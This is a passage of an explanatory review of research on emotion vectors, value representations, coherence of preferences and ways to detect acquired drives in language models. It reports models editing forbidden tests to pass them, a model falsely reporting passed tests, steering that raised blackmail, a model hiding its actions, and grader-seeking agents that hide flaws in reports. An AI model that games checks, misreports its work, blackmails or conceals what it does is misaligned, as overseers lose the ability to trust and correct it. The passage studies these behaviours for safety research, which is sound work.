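Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the extraction in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the best layers, the correlation with human ratings of pleasantness was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, about the same as in Claude. For arousal, the correlation reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with stories written by Gemma, but stayed at about 0.2 or below in both models with stories written by Apertus. Some of what the method finds therefore comes from the stories. The researchers did no steering, so their results show that these models represent pleasantness but not that they use it.

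Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Do LLMs "Feel"?*, 2025) studied how a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, produces emotional language. They gave it 480 descriptions of everyday events, such as a manager's response to a report, and told it to reply in one of six emotions. They then extracted a direction for each emotion from the model's internal activity. When they added these directions back to the activity, without any instruction about emotion, 91 per cent of replies to new events expressed the intended emotion.

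Wang and colleagues then traced which parts of the network contributed most to each direction. Switching off the two to four most important neurons in each layer caused most of the drop produced by switching off many more. Strengthening a selected set of neurons and *attention heads*, the parts that carry information between words, raised the success rate to 99.65 per cent. The sets for different emotions shared only about 6 per cent of their neurons but 45 per cent of their attention heads. Separate dispositions could share machinery in this way, but they measured only tone, which might change without changing the model's decisions.

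The ordinary steering method worked less evenly in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. It produced happiness and surprise more than 92 per cent of the time, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model harder to steer toward negative emotions.

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Anthropic's results on cheating. The researchers had three open models write stories about 50 tasks going well or badly, such as tuning a piano or fixing a leak. The stories contained no cheating and no emotion words. The difference in the models' activity between the two kinds of story gave a direction for "this task is going badly".

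In Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers subtracted this direction while the model worked on a programming task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by breaking an instruction not to edit them. They compared it with other directions at the same strength:

| Direction subtracted | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| none | 97% |
| nostalgia | 83% |
| the task is impossible | 80% |
| desperation | 64% |
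| the task is going badly | 39% |

Subtracting desperation reduced cheating in Qwen, as we would expect from the Claude experiments, but the broader direction reduced it more. A random direction made no difference. Nostalgia also had some effect, so part of the reduction from subtracting desperation may not be specific to desperation.

The results were less consistent in the other two models. Subtracting the "going badly" direction reduced cheating in GPT-OSS-20B from 19 to 4 per cent, but adding it had no effect. In Gemma-4-31B, adding and subtracting it both worked on one task, but neither worked on another, where the instructions didn't make clear whether copying a competitor's file was forbidden.

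### Are emotion vectors quick estimates of value?

If emotions are quick estimates of value, these vectors are an obvious place to look for those estimates in a network. They respond to how things are going, and changing them changes what the model chooses. In Qwen, the "going badly" direction became more active as the number of reported failures rose, up to about ten, but not when a different number in the same sentence rose. After the model cheated, that activity fell almost to its level on solvable tasks. An estimate of future reward should behave this way, because a successful cheat also earns the reward.

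Subtracting twice as much of the direction stopped the cheating completely, but for a bad reason. In 13 of 20 attempts, the model repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after receiving a message that it had failed. The model seems to use this representation to interpret its results, so forcing the representation to an extreme can override the evidence.

However, a single number for value can't explain the blackmail results. Desperation and sadness are both unpleasant, but steering towards desperation increased blackmail, while steering towards sadness or happiness reduced it. Each vector must represent something more specific than good or bad, which fits Emanuel and Eldar's proposal that different emotions serve different functions.

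One such job might be determining when the model stops trying. Qwen submitted honest fixes for longer when a moderate amount of the "going badly" direction was subtracted, although it still identified that the tests contradicted each other. It stopped submitting honest fixes sooner when the direction was added. This resembles Huys's idea that emotions restrict which actions a person considers, though here the restriction removes the honest options first.

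The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text, so they also don't belong to the model the way V belongs to the robot in the corridor. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and they may return to tracking those of Claude's own role when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the current speaker and the other speaker, but the model uses the same pair whoever is speaking. For Williams, this means the vectors lack the "mineness" of a person's own pleasure or pain.

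This objection is weaker when the model is writing as Claude, because the relevant character is then the one acting. The vectors' activations just before a reply correlate more strongly with the reply's emotional content (0.87) than their activations at the end of the user's message do (0.59). The vectors could therefore influence Claude's decisions even though they also represent other people's emotions.

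The vectors' origin is a bigger problem for the prediction that reward creates drives. Anthropic reports that the model largely inherits them from pretraining on human text. In Sonnet 4.5, *post-training* (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant) made the vectors for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and those for high-intensity emotions, such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated", less active. Post-training includes more than reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of this change came from reward. A model may connect repeated failure with desperation and cheating because people in its training text did, even if no reward strengthened that connection.

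Nobody has shown that the emotion vectors predict future reward. A good test would measure them early in many attempts at a task, check whether they predict the final scores, and then change what earns reward to see whether the vectors change too.

### A direction that tracks expected success

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) came closer to such a test, with a different direction in a small model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers used 300 conversations about a guessing game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They compared the model's activity before and after the point where the player, having worked out the rule, satisfies it in the next paragraph. They call the difference the value axis.

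The axis also carried over from the game to mathematics problems, where its activity dropped just before the model changed its approach and was higher when the model believed its answer was correct. Steering towards high value made the model persist with its current approach, and steering towards low value made it backtrack.

Training could also change what the model valued. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to prefer particular words, such as "grapefruit", by showing them pairs of preferred and rejected choices. The preferred word had the highest value among the options 21 per cent of the time before this training, which is close to chance, and 36 per cent of the time afterwards. When the researchers told some of these models to use their preferred word when naming things in a program, the models also wrote fewer explanatory comments, as if they were more confident in the code.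 The models had attached value to a word that had merely been paired with approval, and that value then affected an unrelated task, much as a good mood affected the robot's estimate for its next dock.

But raising the value of a word in a list of options did not make the model choose it more often. The value axis seems to measure confidence in what the model is already doing, which is closer to V than to Q. Adding emotion vectors to the options did change the model's choices. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built their own version of the value axis and found almost no overlap with their "going badly" direction, though the two constructions differ enough that the low overlap could be an artefact. A model may therefore have several representations of how well things are going, each with a different use.

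Williams describes an experiment by Han and colleagues that connects such a representation to reinforcement learning. They trained a small model to navigate a maze made of emojis, in which one emoji gave a reward and another a penalty. After training, the model represented the two outcomes in nearly opposite directions. Steering along this axis also affected confidence and backtracking in unrelated tasks, even in copies that had never trained on the maze. The researchers concluded that the axis already existed and that training had connected the maze to it. Reward might often work like this in language models, by attaching new things to an existing representation of good and bad.

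### Emotions or situations?

Peiris doubts that the vectors represent emotions at all. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector derived from stories about desperation will also encode the situation of having few options left. On this view, the model recognises such a situation and continues as the characters in its training text would. The desperation vector only partly reflects that process.

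Peiris's evidence includes a case in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds satisfaction odd here because the model had achieved nothing. But an estimate of value can be wrong, and the model's estimate would be high if it expected its proof to pass. So this case fits the value account as well as it fits hers.

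Another of Peiris's examples is harder to explain by emotion alone. In other tests of Mythos Preview, steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common. Steering towards negative emotions made the model deliberate more and do less damage, but so did steering with a vector for perfectionism, which is a personality trait. Peiris suggests that each vector that reduced the damage put the model in a situation that calls for care.

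The Qwen experiment offers some evidence against Peiris. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the "going badly" direction into the part that 53 emotion directions could account for and the remainder. Subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating from 97 to 33 per cent, while subtracting the same amount of the remainder reduced it only to 70 per cent. If emotion were only a stand-in for the situation, we might expect the opposite. This doesn't refute Peiris, because the emotion directions may contain information about situations, and the remainder may contain a lot that is irrelevant.

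Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in cases where Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. Anthropic had analysed these cases using features for concealment and strategic manipulation but reported no emotion measurements. If the emotion vectors did not change while those features were active, something other than the emotions would be causing the behaviour.

Goldenberg and Gross object on different grounds. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, but they think Claude's emotion vectors only change what it writes, as any other feature of the context would. They also note that the same human emotion produces varying patterns of brain activity, so a single consistent vector for fear seems to them more like knowledge of what the word means than an emotion.

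They are right that Anthropic's study didn't show the broad changes that a human emotion brings. But a fixed structure doesn't rule such changes out, because what a network attends to depends on its current activity, and a model that writes out its reasoning can vary how long it reasons. Mythos Preview's extra deliberation and the change in how long Qwen persisted are both changes in how a model works on a problem. Researchers could test directly for narrowed attention by steering a model towards fear and checking whether it overlooks details unrelated to the threat.

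## Do separate drives merge into one objective as agents become more capable?

Suppose the tidying robot has two drives that concern toys. One favours leaving toys where a child can reach them, and the other favours a clear floor. The child loves the train set and the blocks get everywhere, so the drives give these scores:

| Toy | Access score if left out | Tidiness score if put away |
|---|---|---|
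| Train set | 3 | 1 |
| Blocks | 1 | 3 |

When the drive for access is stronger, the robot takes both toys out. An hour later the drive for tidiness is stronger, and the robot puts them both back. Each toy is out half the time, so each drive gets an average score of (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, and the robot drains its battery undoing its own work. If it instead puts each toy wherever the score is higher, the train set stays out, the blocks stay in their box, and each drive gets a steady 3.

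An agent that can reflect on its own behaviour has a reason to look for such a rule, and a more capable agent should be better at finding one. Other agents could also exploit conflicts between its drives. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone could charge it a penny each time to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C. It would end up with C again, three pence poorer.

The rule doesn't have to treat the drives equally. If access counted four times as much as tidiness, both toys would stay out and the drive for tidiness would go entirely unsatisfied. Settling a conflict can therefore suppress a drive, and the need for consistency doesn't determine which one.

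### Compiling heuristics into goals

In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis describes how an agent with many competing habits might develop something close to one objective. The agent starts with *heuristics*, each of which recommends an action in response to some part of the situation. Training then adds a general-purpose search that can work out how to reach any goal.

Ruthenis expects the agent's heuristics to control this search at first, and doesn't expect training to aim it directly at reward. Training improves the agent in small steps, and the heuristics contain a lot of knowledge about what works that the agent has never made explicit, which a search that bypassed them would lose. Pain can set the problem the search has to solve, fear can keep it away from certain plans, and alarm can override its result. Fear has much the same role in Huys and Renz's theory.

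The search works better if the agent knows what its heuristics are for. The agent can observe when each heuristic becomes active, imagine how it would respond in other situations, and infer a goal behind it. It can then combine the goals, which Ruthenis calls "value compilation". In his example, a vain man who grew up liking expensive cars and silk pillows concludes that he really values signs of high status, and will now happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. *Value systematization* describes a similar process, and compares it to the way evolutionary theory explained scattered animal behaviours as traits that increase fitness.

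If two goals conflict, the agent can work out which desires one of them serves and satisfy those desires another way. A person who wants both to smoke and to stay healthy might realise that they smoke to relax and feel cool, and carry a stylish fidget toy instead.

The order in which a person has experiences affects the values they settle on. Someone who lives in a country with few spiders, and enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them, may decide that they like spiders. If they then move somewhere with many spiders and discover that they are afraid of them, they may settle on liking spiders from a distance. If they had felt the fear first, they might never have thought of themselves as liking spiders. Some heuristics can also interfere with the compiling, as when a person treats a moral rule as beyond question and accepts some inconsistency to keep it.

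Ruthenis expects strong pressure towards a single goal, because settling every conflict case by case is slow and because narrow goals give no guidance in unfamiliar surroundings. But he allows that the agent may end up with several values, though far fewer than it had heuristics. Even a fully unified goal would be a proxy for the training objective, since the agent would have built it from its heuristics.

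This thought experiment fits some learners better than others. It assumes that the heuristics come before the search, whereas a language model can already plan in words when reinforcement learning begins. It also assumes that an agent can act on what it learns about itself, but Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it kept writing 48 and couldn't stop.

Ruthenis also points out that when a person adopts a compiled value, later rewards strengthen it and the older values may fade. But a network whose weights no longer change keeps its original heuristics, and the compiled value exists only in its current reasoning. A language model might then have to compile the value again in every conversation, unless further training stored it.

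### Why drives might stay separate

The robot that leaves the train set out has settled the conflict between access and tidiness, but it still cares about both. If someone gave it a third toy, it would need both scores to decide what to do. Likewise, an agent that made consistent trade-offs among a hundred drives would still value a hundred things.

People reflect without ending up with one aim. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that people have projects and get better at them, but take up new ones without requiring that they serve some grand project. The commenter also thinks the few things they did as an infant were easier to see as serving a few clear ends, such as getting fed. On this view, new abilities can make an agent less unified, because it has more parts to coordinate. The commenter would call Google less coherent now than when it had ten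 employees, though it is far more capable.

Resolving conflicts also takes effort. If a conflict wastes one minute a day and takes ten hours of thought to resolve, the agent needs 600 days to recover the time. Another participant observes that a capable agent can often tolerate the waste and pursue its goals anyway. The exception is an agent with very long-term or unlimited ambitions, which gains more from resolving its conflicts early.

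Fast heuristics remain useful too. A person who can plan still does better to jump back from a snake before thinking, and may decide on reflection that the reflex is worth keeping. Turner's argument about the burden of constant search supports this, as does Gros's observation that animals with greater cognitive abilities have more emotional states. The compactness argument supports merging drives, but it supports shared machinery more clearly than a single goal.

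### Consistency, simplicity and reward

Much of the disagreement comes from treating consistent choices, a single simple goal and the pursuit of reward as one thing. They can come apart:

| Agent | Consistent choices | Single simple goal | Pursues reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that keeps moving the toys | no | no | no |
| Robot that puts each toy where its score is higher | yes | no | no |
| Game agent that only ever runs right | yes | yes | no |
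| Model that only wants to please its grader | yes | yes | yes |

An agent's choices are consistent in the technical sense if it can compare any two outcomes and its preferences never form a cycle. For a finite list of outcomes, we can then give each one a number, its *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. The agent can be consistent whether these utilities all depend on one simple quantity, such as the number of paperclips, or are unrelated to each other.

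An agent with a single goal can also look inconsistent. The grader-pleasing model will be honest when it thinks the grader rewards honesty and dishonest when it thinks otherwise, as the late version of o3 was in Højmark's tests. Its values would seem contradictory to someone who measured only its honesty.

### Do stated preferences fit on one scale?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models make consistent choices. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they preferred, "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly, swapped the order of the options, and combined the answers into a probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

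They then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts its input into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1, each with a σ of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76 per cent of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Preference cycles also became rarer, falling below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three outcomes are cycles. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

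This is good evidence that larger models choose more consistently, at least when they answer with one letter, but it isn't evidence that they have a simple goal. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. An exchange rate like this relates two things that the model values separately, and it is hard to see what single aim would produce it.

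One of their results suggests that larger models are less consistent in one respect. When the models chose between money now and more money later, larger ones came closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which the value of a delayed sum is roughly the sum divided by (1 + k × delay). If k is 1 per month, $1,500 in a month is worth $750 today, so the agent takes $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, $1,000 after 12 months is worth $77 and $1,500 after 13 months is worth $107, so the agent plans to wait for the $1,500. But once the 12 months have passed, it takes the $1,000. The fixed discount rate γ that the corridor robot uses never causes such a reversal.

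The biggest doubt is that a forced choice may not reveal a preference, because a model that doesn't care must still answer A or B, and small cues may decide which. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) report in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to questions about saving people from different countries, GPT-4o chose it every time. They also cite Ajayi and colleagues, who tested whether models that prefer A to B also prefer an improved version of A to B, as they should. Models at every level of ability often did not.

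*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether one scale is enough to predict a model's preferences. Seven open models chose between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. In one task, they decided which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

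A mixture of consistent rankings can cause such cycles. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings at random: A, B, C; or B, C, A; or C, A, B. It then chooses A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures like this often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. (Mazeika's formula allows more noise for some outcomes than others, which could explain some of the irregularities, but not an outright cycle.)

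If drives merged with scale, larger models should need fewer rankings. Gemma 3 12B needed about two for the car dilemmas, and the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B needed only one. But for judging jokes, Gemma 3 needed one and Gemma 4 about three. A model can also need several rankings without having several drives. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five to compare city populations, and since a model doesn't have five motives concerning city sizes, the extra rankings probably reflect confusion.

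Even a consistent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated Mazeika's procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Sometimes the outcome was one the model ranked highly and sometimes one it ranked low. Judges who couldn't see the promise compared the results:

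| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| high-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| strong request for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "world-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could do better work when asked, and they did worse work for a harmful cause, so they had not simply missed the promise. But their own rankings made no clear difference to the quality of their work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Many of these stated preferences may therefore not be drives, or may not have been active during the work.

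Other tests provide more evidence of stable preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found broadly stable preferences in economic choices, and showed that further training could give a model a chosen tolerance for risk. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied choices between real tasks and cited earlier work that found only moderate coherence in models' actual choices. Consistency probably depends a good deal on the kind of choice.

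### Erratic errors on long tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time, as we might expect if they pursued a wrong goal, or differently each time. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much individual results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, which is squared bias plus variance. For example, two models might each fail 10 per cent of software tests. The first always fails the same tests and passes the rest, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second passes each test 90 per cent of the time. For each test, its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.10 = 90 per cent.

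The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. In every setting, errors became more erratic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half were about as accurate as the shorter half but had much higher error-incoherence.

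Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat more erratic ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. In the larger of these networks, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

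*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence has little to do with how dangerous or goal-directed a system is. A nearly perfect model with tiny variance and even less bias would count as extremely incoherent, while a broken one that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that consistency stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. A member of the research team replied that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. Hägele and colleagues now describe the link between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and the effect of long tasks as their most robust finding.

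That finding may have an explanation that doesn't involve the models' motives. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers seem plausible than a short one, whoever is reasoning. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes. Variation can also be deliberate, as when a good rock-paper-scissors player varies their moves to win.

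Later work on coding agents found both kinds of error. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents from 11 model families gradually drifted away from strategies that would have worked, although they failed some tasks consistently. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gave four models 50 tasks each and found that Llama 4 consistently produced wrong solutions on 33 and GPT-5 on 19. Three or more models got some of the same tasks wrong, which suggests that they misread those tasks in the same way, so a systematic error doesn't have to come from a drive either.

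Graham and colleagues reanalysed Hägele's data and found that most conventional measures of consistency improved with model size. They also ran their own test, with 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had a clearly desirable answer, to rule out ambiguity and indifference. Each model answered each question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including recent ones, held about 1.06 positions per question on average. (If 19 answers agree and one contradicts them, the measure gives 1.22.)

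Models further trained on narrow sets of examples, such as insecure code, were much less consistent. One gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. Adding ordinary examples to the training data restored consistency in the models where the researchers tried it. The further training used imitation, not reward, but the results suggest that consistency depends on the breadth of training as well as on ability, and that a capable model can lose it.

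Mazeika's and Hägele's main results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to each question and checked whether the combined preferences were consistent with one another. Hägele and colleagues measured how much individual attempts varied. When they combined the answers from several attempts by o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. Combining answers therefore removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured but keeps the underlying preferences that Mazeika and colleagues tested.

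How consistent an agent looks also depends on the length of the task. An agent that takes the right action 99 per cent of the time looks very consistent in a single choice. But if a task needs 100 right actions in a row, the agent will succeed only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and it will fail at different points on different attempts. Either experiment would give much the same result whether the agent had one goal or fifty.

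Hägele's tasks were also poorly suited to finding drives aimed at proxies, because the researchers believed that training had rewarded roughly the right thing on them. They expect systematic errors to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. The CoinRun agent's failures were systematic in this way, and a more skilled agent would only have reached the wall more reliably.

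## How could acquired drives be detected?

Redwood Research describes two agents, one that cares about its reward for a whole attempt and one that cares only about the reward credited to its current action. The two behave identically if a single reward arrives at the end. Suppose both have trained this way on a coding task in which they write a program and then a report on it.

Now suppose the developers score the two steps separately. The program earns 5 points for passing its tests. The report earns 1 point if it admits a flaw, but if it does, the developers take away the program's 5 points.

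| Choice in the report | Total for the attempt | Credited to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the flaw | 5 | 0 |
| Admit the flaw | 1 | 1 |

An agent that cares about the whole attempt hides the flaw, and one that cares only about its current action admits it. Nothing in the training record could have told us which to expect. In terms of probability,

odds after = odds before × P(action | first goal) / P(action | second goal)

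If an action is equally likely under both goals, the fraction is 1, and even a million training attempts won't change the odds. If hiding the flaw is 90 per cent likely under one goal and 10 per cent likely under the other, a single report changes the odds ninefold.

Researchers therefore need situations in which the candidate drives would produce different behaviour. For the CoinRun agent, moving the coin was enough to tell them apart, and training on more varied levels largely fixed the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) explains why more varied training may not fix reward-seeking. A model that correctly anticipates what the grader will reward will earn full reward in the new situations too, so training never penalises the motive.

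Explanations based on drives can also be too flexible to test. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* acknowledges that its definition of a motivation can describe any behaviour, since we can always suppose that the system had a separate drive to do exactly what it did in each situation. Drives assigned this way fit the system's past behaviour but don't predict what it will do next.

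Acquired drives can also be hard to distinguish from acquired beliefs. Suppose a well-meaning model loses reward because it didn't hard-code the expected answers into a program. Training might make it want to hard-code answers, or it might make it believe that its developers want this. The code would look the same either way. But convincing the model that its developers dislike the practice should stop the behavior if it comes from the belief, and not if it comes from the drive.

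### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have a similar problem with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it wants the food or out of habit. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then made one group averse to the food it had earned and a control group averse to the free food. When both groups were allowed to press the lever again, with no food delivered, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less.

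The rats got no food during the test, so they couldn't learn from experience that pressing now produced something unpleasant. To press less, a rat had to combine what it knew about the lever with its new aversion to the food. A learner that had only stored a value for pressing would have kept pressing as before. The control group had also acquired an aversion of about the same strength, so a general loss of motivation doesn't explain the difference.

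Later studies often use two rewards and make one less attractive by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*, rats had an hour of free access to either food pellets or sugar solution, then ten minutes with both levers and no rewards. The result is a single number:

index = (presses for the valued reward − presses for the devalued reward) / (all presses)

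A rat that presses 60 times on one lever and 20 times on the other scores (60 − 20)/(60 + 20) = 0.5. A rat that ignores the change in a reward's value presses both levers equally and scores 0. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less for a flavour they had just had plenty of.

To run the test on an artificial agent, researchers could use the game in which the agent hoarded keys. They would first teach it, in a separate room with no keys, that opening a chest now brings a penalty. Then they would freeze its weights, return it to the original game and count the keys it collected. If it had collected keys only as a means of opening chests, it should now collect fewer. Langosco's experiment did not answer this question because it changed the number of keys and chests but not the value of opening a chest.

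The devaluation has to be new to the agent. Suppose a robot has one button for battery charge and another for cleaning fluid, and the researchers fill its fluid tank before the test. If the tank was often full during training, the robot may have stored a low value for pressing the fluid button in that state. It would then leave the button alone and pass the test without considering what the button does.

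Researchers could devalue an outcome for a language model by telling it that circumstances have changed. Suppose a model writes long comments in its code, and researchers tell it that reviewers no longer read them. If the comments become shorter, the model was probably writing them for the reviewers. If they don't, the model may have a habit, it may value comments for their own sake, or it may not believe what it was told. A failure to respond is therefore harder to interpret in a model than in a rat that has just been ill.

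Habits can also be hard to produce on purpose. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to do so in people. In one test, volunteers first learned to avoid electric shocks to both wrists. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode and told the volunteers that no more shocks would come to that wrist. The test had only nine trials, three for each signal. An artificial agent at least removes that limit, because researchers can restore the same saved copy and repeat the test thousands of times.

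### Judging an ambiguous signal

Devaluation tests what an action is for, whereas *Cognitive bias and affective state* (Harding, Paul and Mendl, 2004) looked for a lasting state that affects many decisions. Rats learned to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to hold back when they heard another to avoid a burst of white noise. The researchers then played tones of intermediate pitch. Rats that lived in unpredictable housing, which produces a mild depression-like state, were less likely than other rats to treat these tones as a sign of food.

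A small calculation shows what might have changed. Let p be the rat's estimate that a tone means food, F the value of the food and N the unpleasantness of the noise. Pressing is worthwhile when pF is greater than (1 − p)N, which means when

p > N / (F + N)

If F and N are both 1, the rat presses when p is above 0.5, so it presses for a tone with a p of 0.6. It would stop if it became more pessimistic and p fell to 0.4. It would also stop if it disliked the noise twice as much, because the threshold would rise to 0.67. The test reveals a bias but doesn't show whether the rat's expectations or its values have shifted.

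*Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* offers another explanation, in which an experience moves the curve linking each stimulus to the strength of the response. By testing many tones, an experimenter could see whether the whole curve had moved sideways or the animal was responding less to everything.

Researchers could train an artificial agent to act on one signal and hold back on another, put it through a series of failures on an unrelated task, and then show it signals in between the two. An agent without memory can't show a bias, because its earlier failures can't affect what it does now. A language model has the record of its failures in the text it is reading, but it may hold back because that record is good evidence that the environment is harsh. The failures would therefore have to come from a task that plainly has no bearing on the present one, and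 a second copy of the model should read about somebody else's failures for comparison.

That version tests for a passing state. To test for a change that training has made to the weights, researchers could train one copy of a model on tasks where it mostly succeeds and another on tasks where it mostly fails, then give both the same ambiguous signals with no preceding history.

### Four marks of an emotion state

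The four features of an emotion described earlier come from Anderson and Adolphs's *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (2014). They treat emotional behaviour as the expression of an internal state, and note that researchers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether emotions cause such behaviour or result from it. They think the best way to investigate this question is to study animals such as fruit flies, because researchers can alter the animals' genes. A neural network is even easier to experiment on, because a researcher can change any number inside it and run the same moment again.

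Each feature suggests a measurement:

- **Valence:** offer the agent a choice between a situation that produced the state and a neutral one.
- **Intensity:** increase the number of failures and check whether the state and the behaviour change together.
- **Persistence:** stop the failures, switch to other work and count the steps until the internal activity has fallen halfway back to normal.
- **Generality:** check whether different triggers produce the same state, and whether the state affects unrelated decisions.

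*Examining affective structure in chickens* measured all four through the birds' preferences for places. It also explains that intensity and persistence need separate tests because a punisher's effect may be mild but lasting, or powerful but brief. The two checks for generality can also give different results. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* defines generality by the range of contexts and triggers, while the punished animals in Paul and Mendl illustrate the range of effects.

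The emotion vectors in Claude have valence, vary in strength and affect unrelated tasks, but it is doubtful that they persist, because they mostly follow the text at hand. A state could have all four features without favouring any particular outcome, so tests for these features are better suited to finding something like a mood than a drive.

### Reading and removing parts of a network

Researchers can use internal methods to look for a drive before it affects behaviour. A *probe* is a formula that researchers fit to a network's internal activity to predict some fact, such as whether a grader will score the current task. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results.

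Højmark and colleagues summarise two results from Anthropic's system cards. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training attempts, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes showed that the model represented easy-to-hack tasks differently from hard-to-hack ones, and the difference grew during training.

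A probe shows that a network contains some information, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe could recover the colour of the walls from a robot's camera images even if wall colour had no effect on what the robot did. Steering can test whether the network uses the information. When Anthropic steered Fable 5 against its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is consistent with the model using information about the grader to earn reward. But steering might also have lowered the reward by making the model worse at identifying what the task required, since graders usually check for those requirements.

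Researchers can also remove a component, for example by setting some weights to zero or by deleting one direction from the network's activity. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests measuring the component's influence by how much its removal changes the probabilities of the network's actions:

influence = KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the normal probability of action a, P(a) is its probability after the removal, and the sum is over all actions. This quantity, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is zero when the probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more.

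Suppose the tidying robot sees litter in a blue room and reaches for it 80 per cent of the time. Without its computation for litter, it reaches 50 per cent of the time, so that computation's influence is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.22

Without its computation for blue walls, the agent still reaches 75 per cent of the time. The influence of blue walls is 0.007, about one thirtieth as much. Researchers can see which computations gain influence by repeating the measurement on versions of the agent saved during training.

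The measure depends on which situations researchers test. If litter appears in only one room in a hundred, the average influence of the litter computation is about 0.002, even though it matters a great deal in the rooms that have litter. Researchers who rely on such an average could easily miss a narrow drive that is active only in rare situations.

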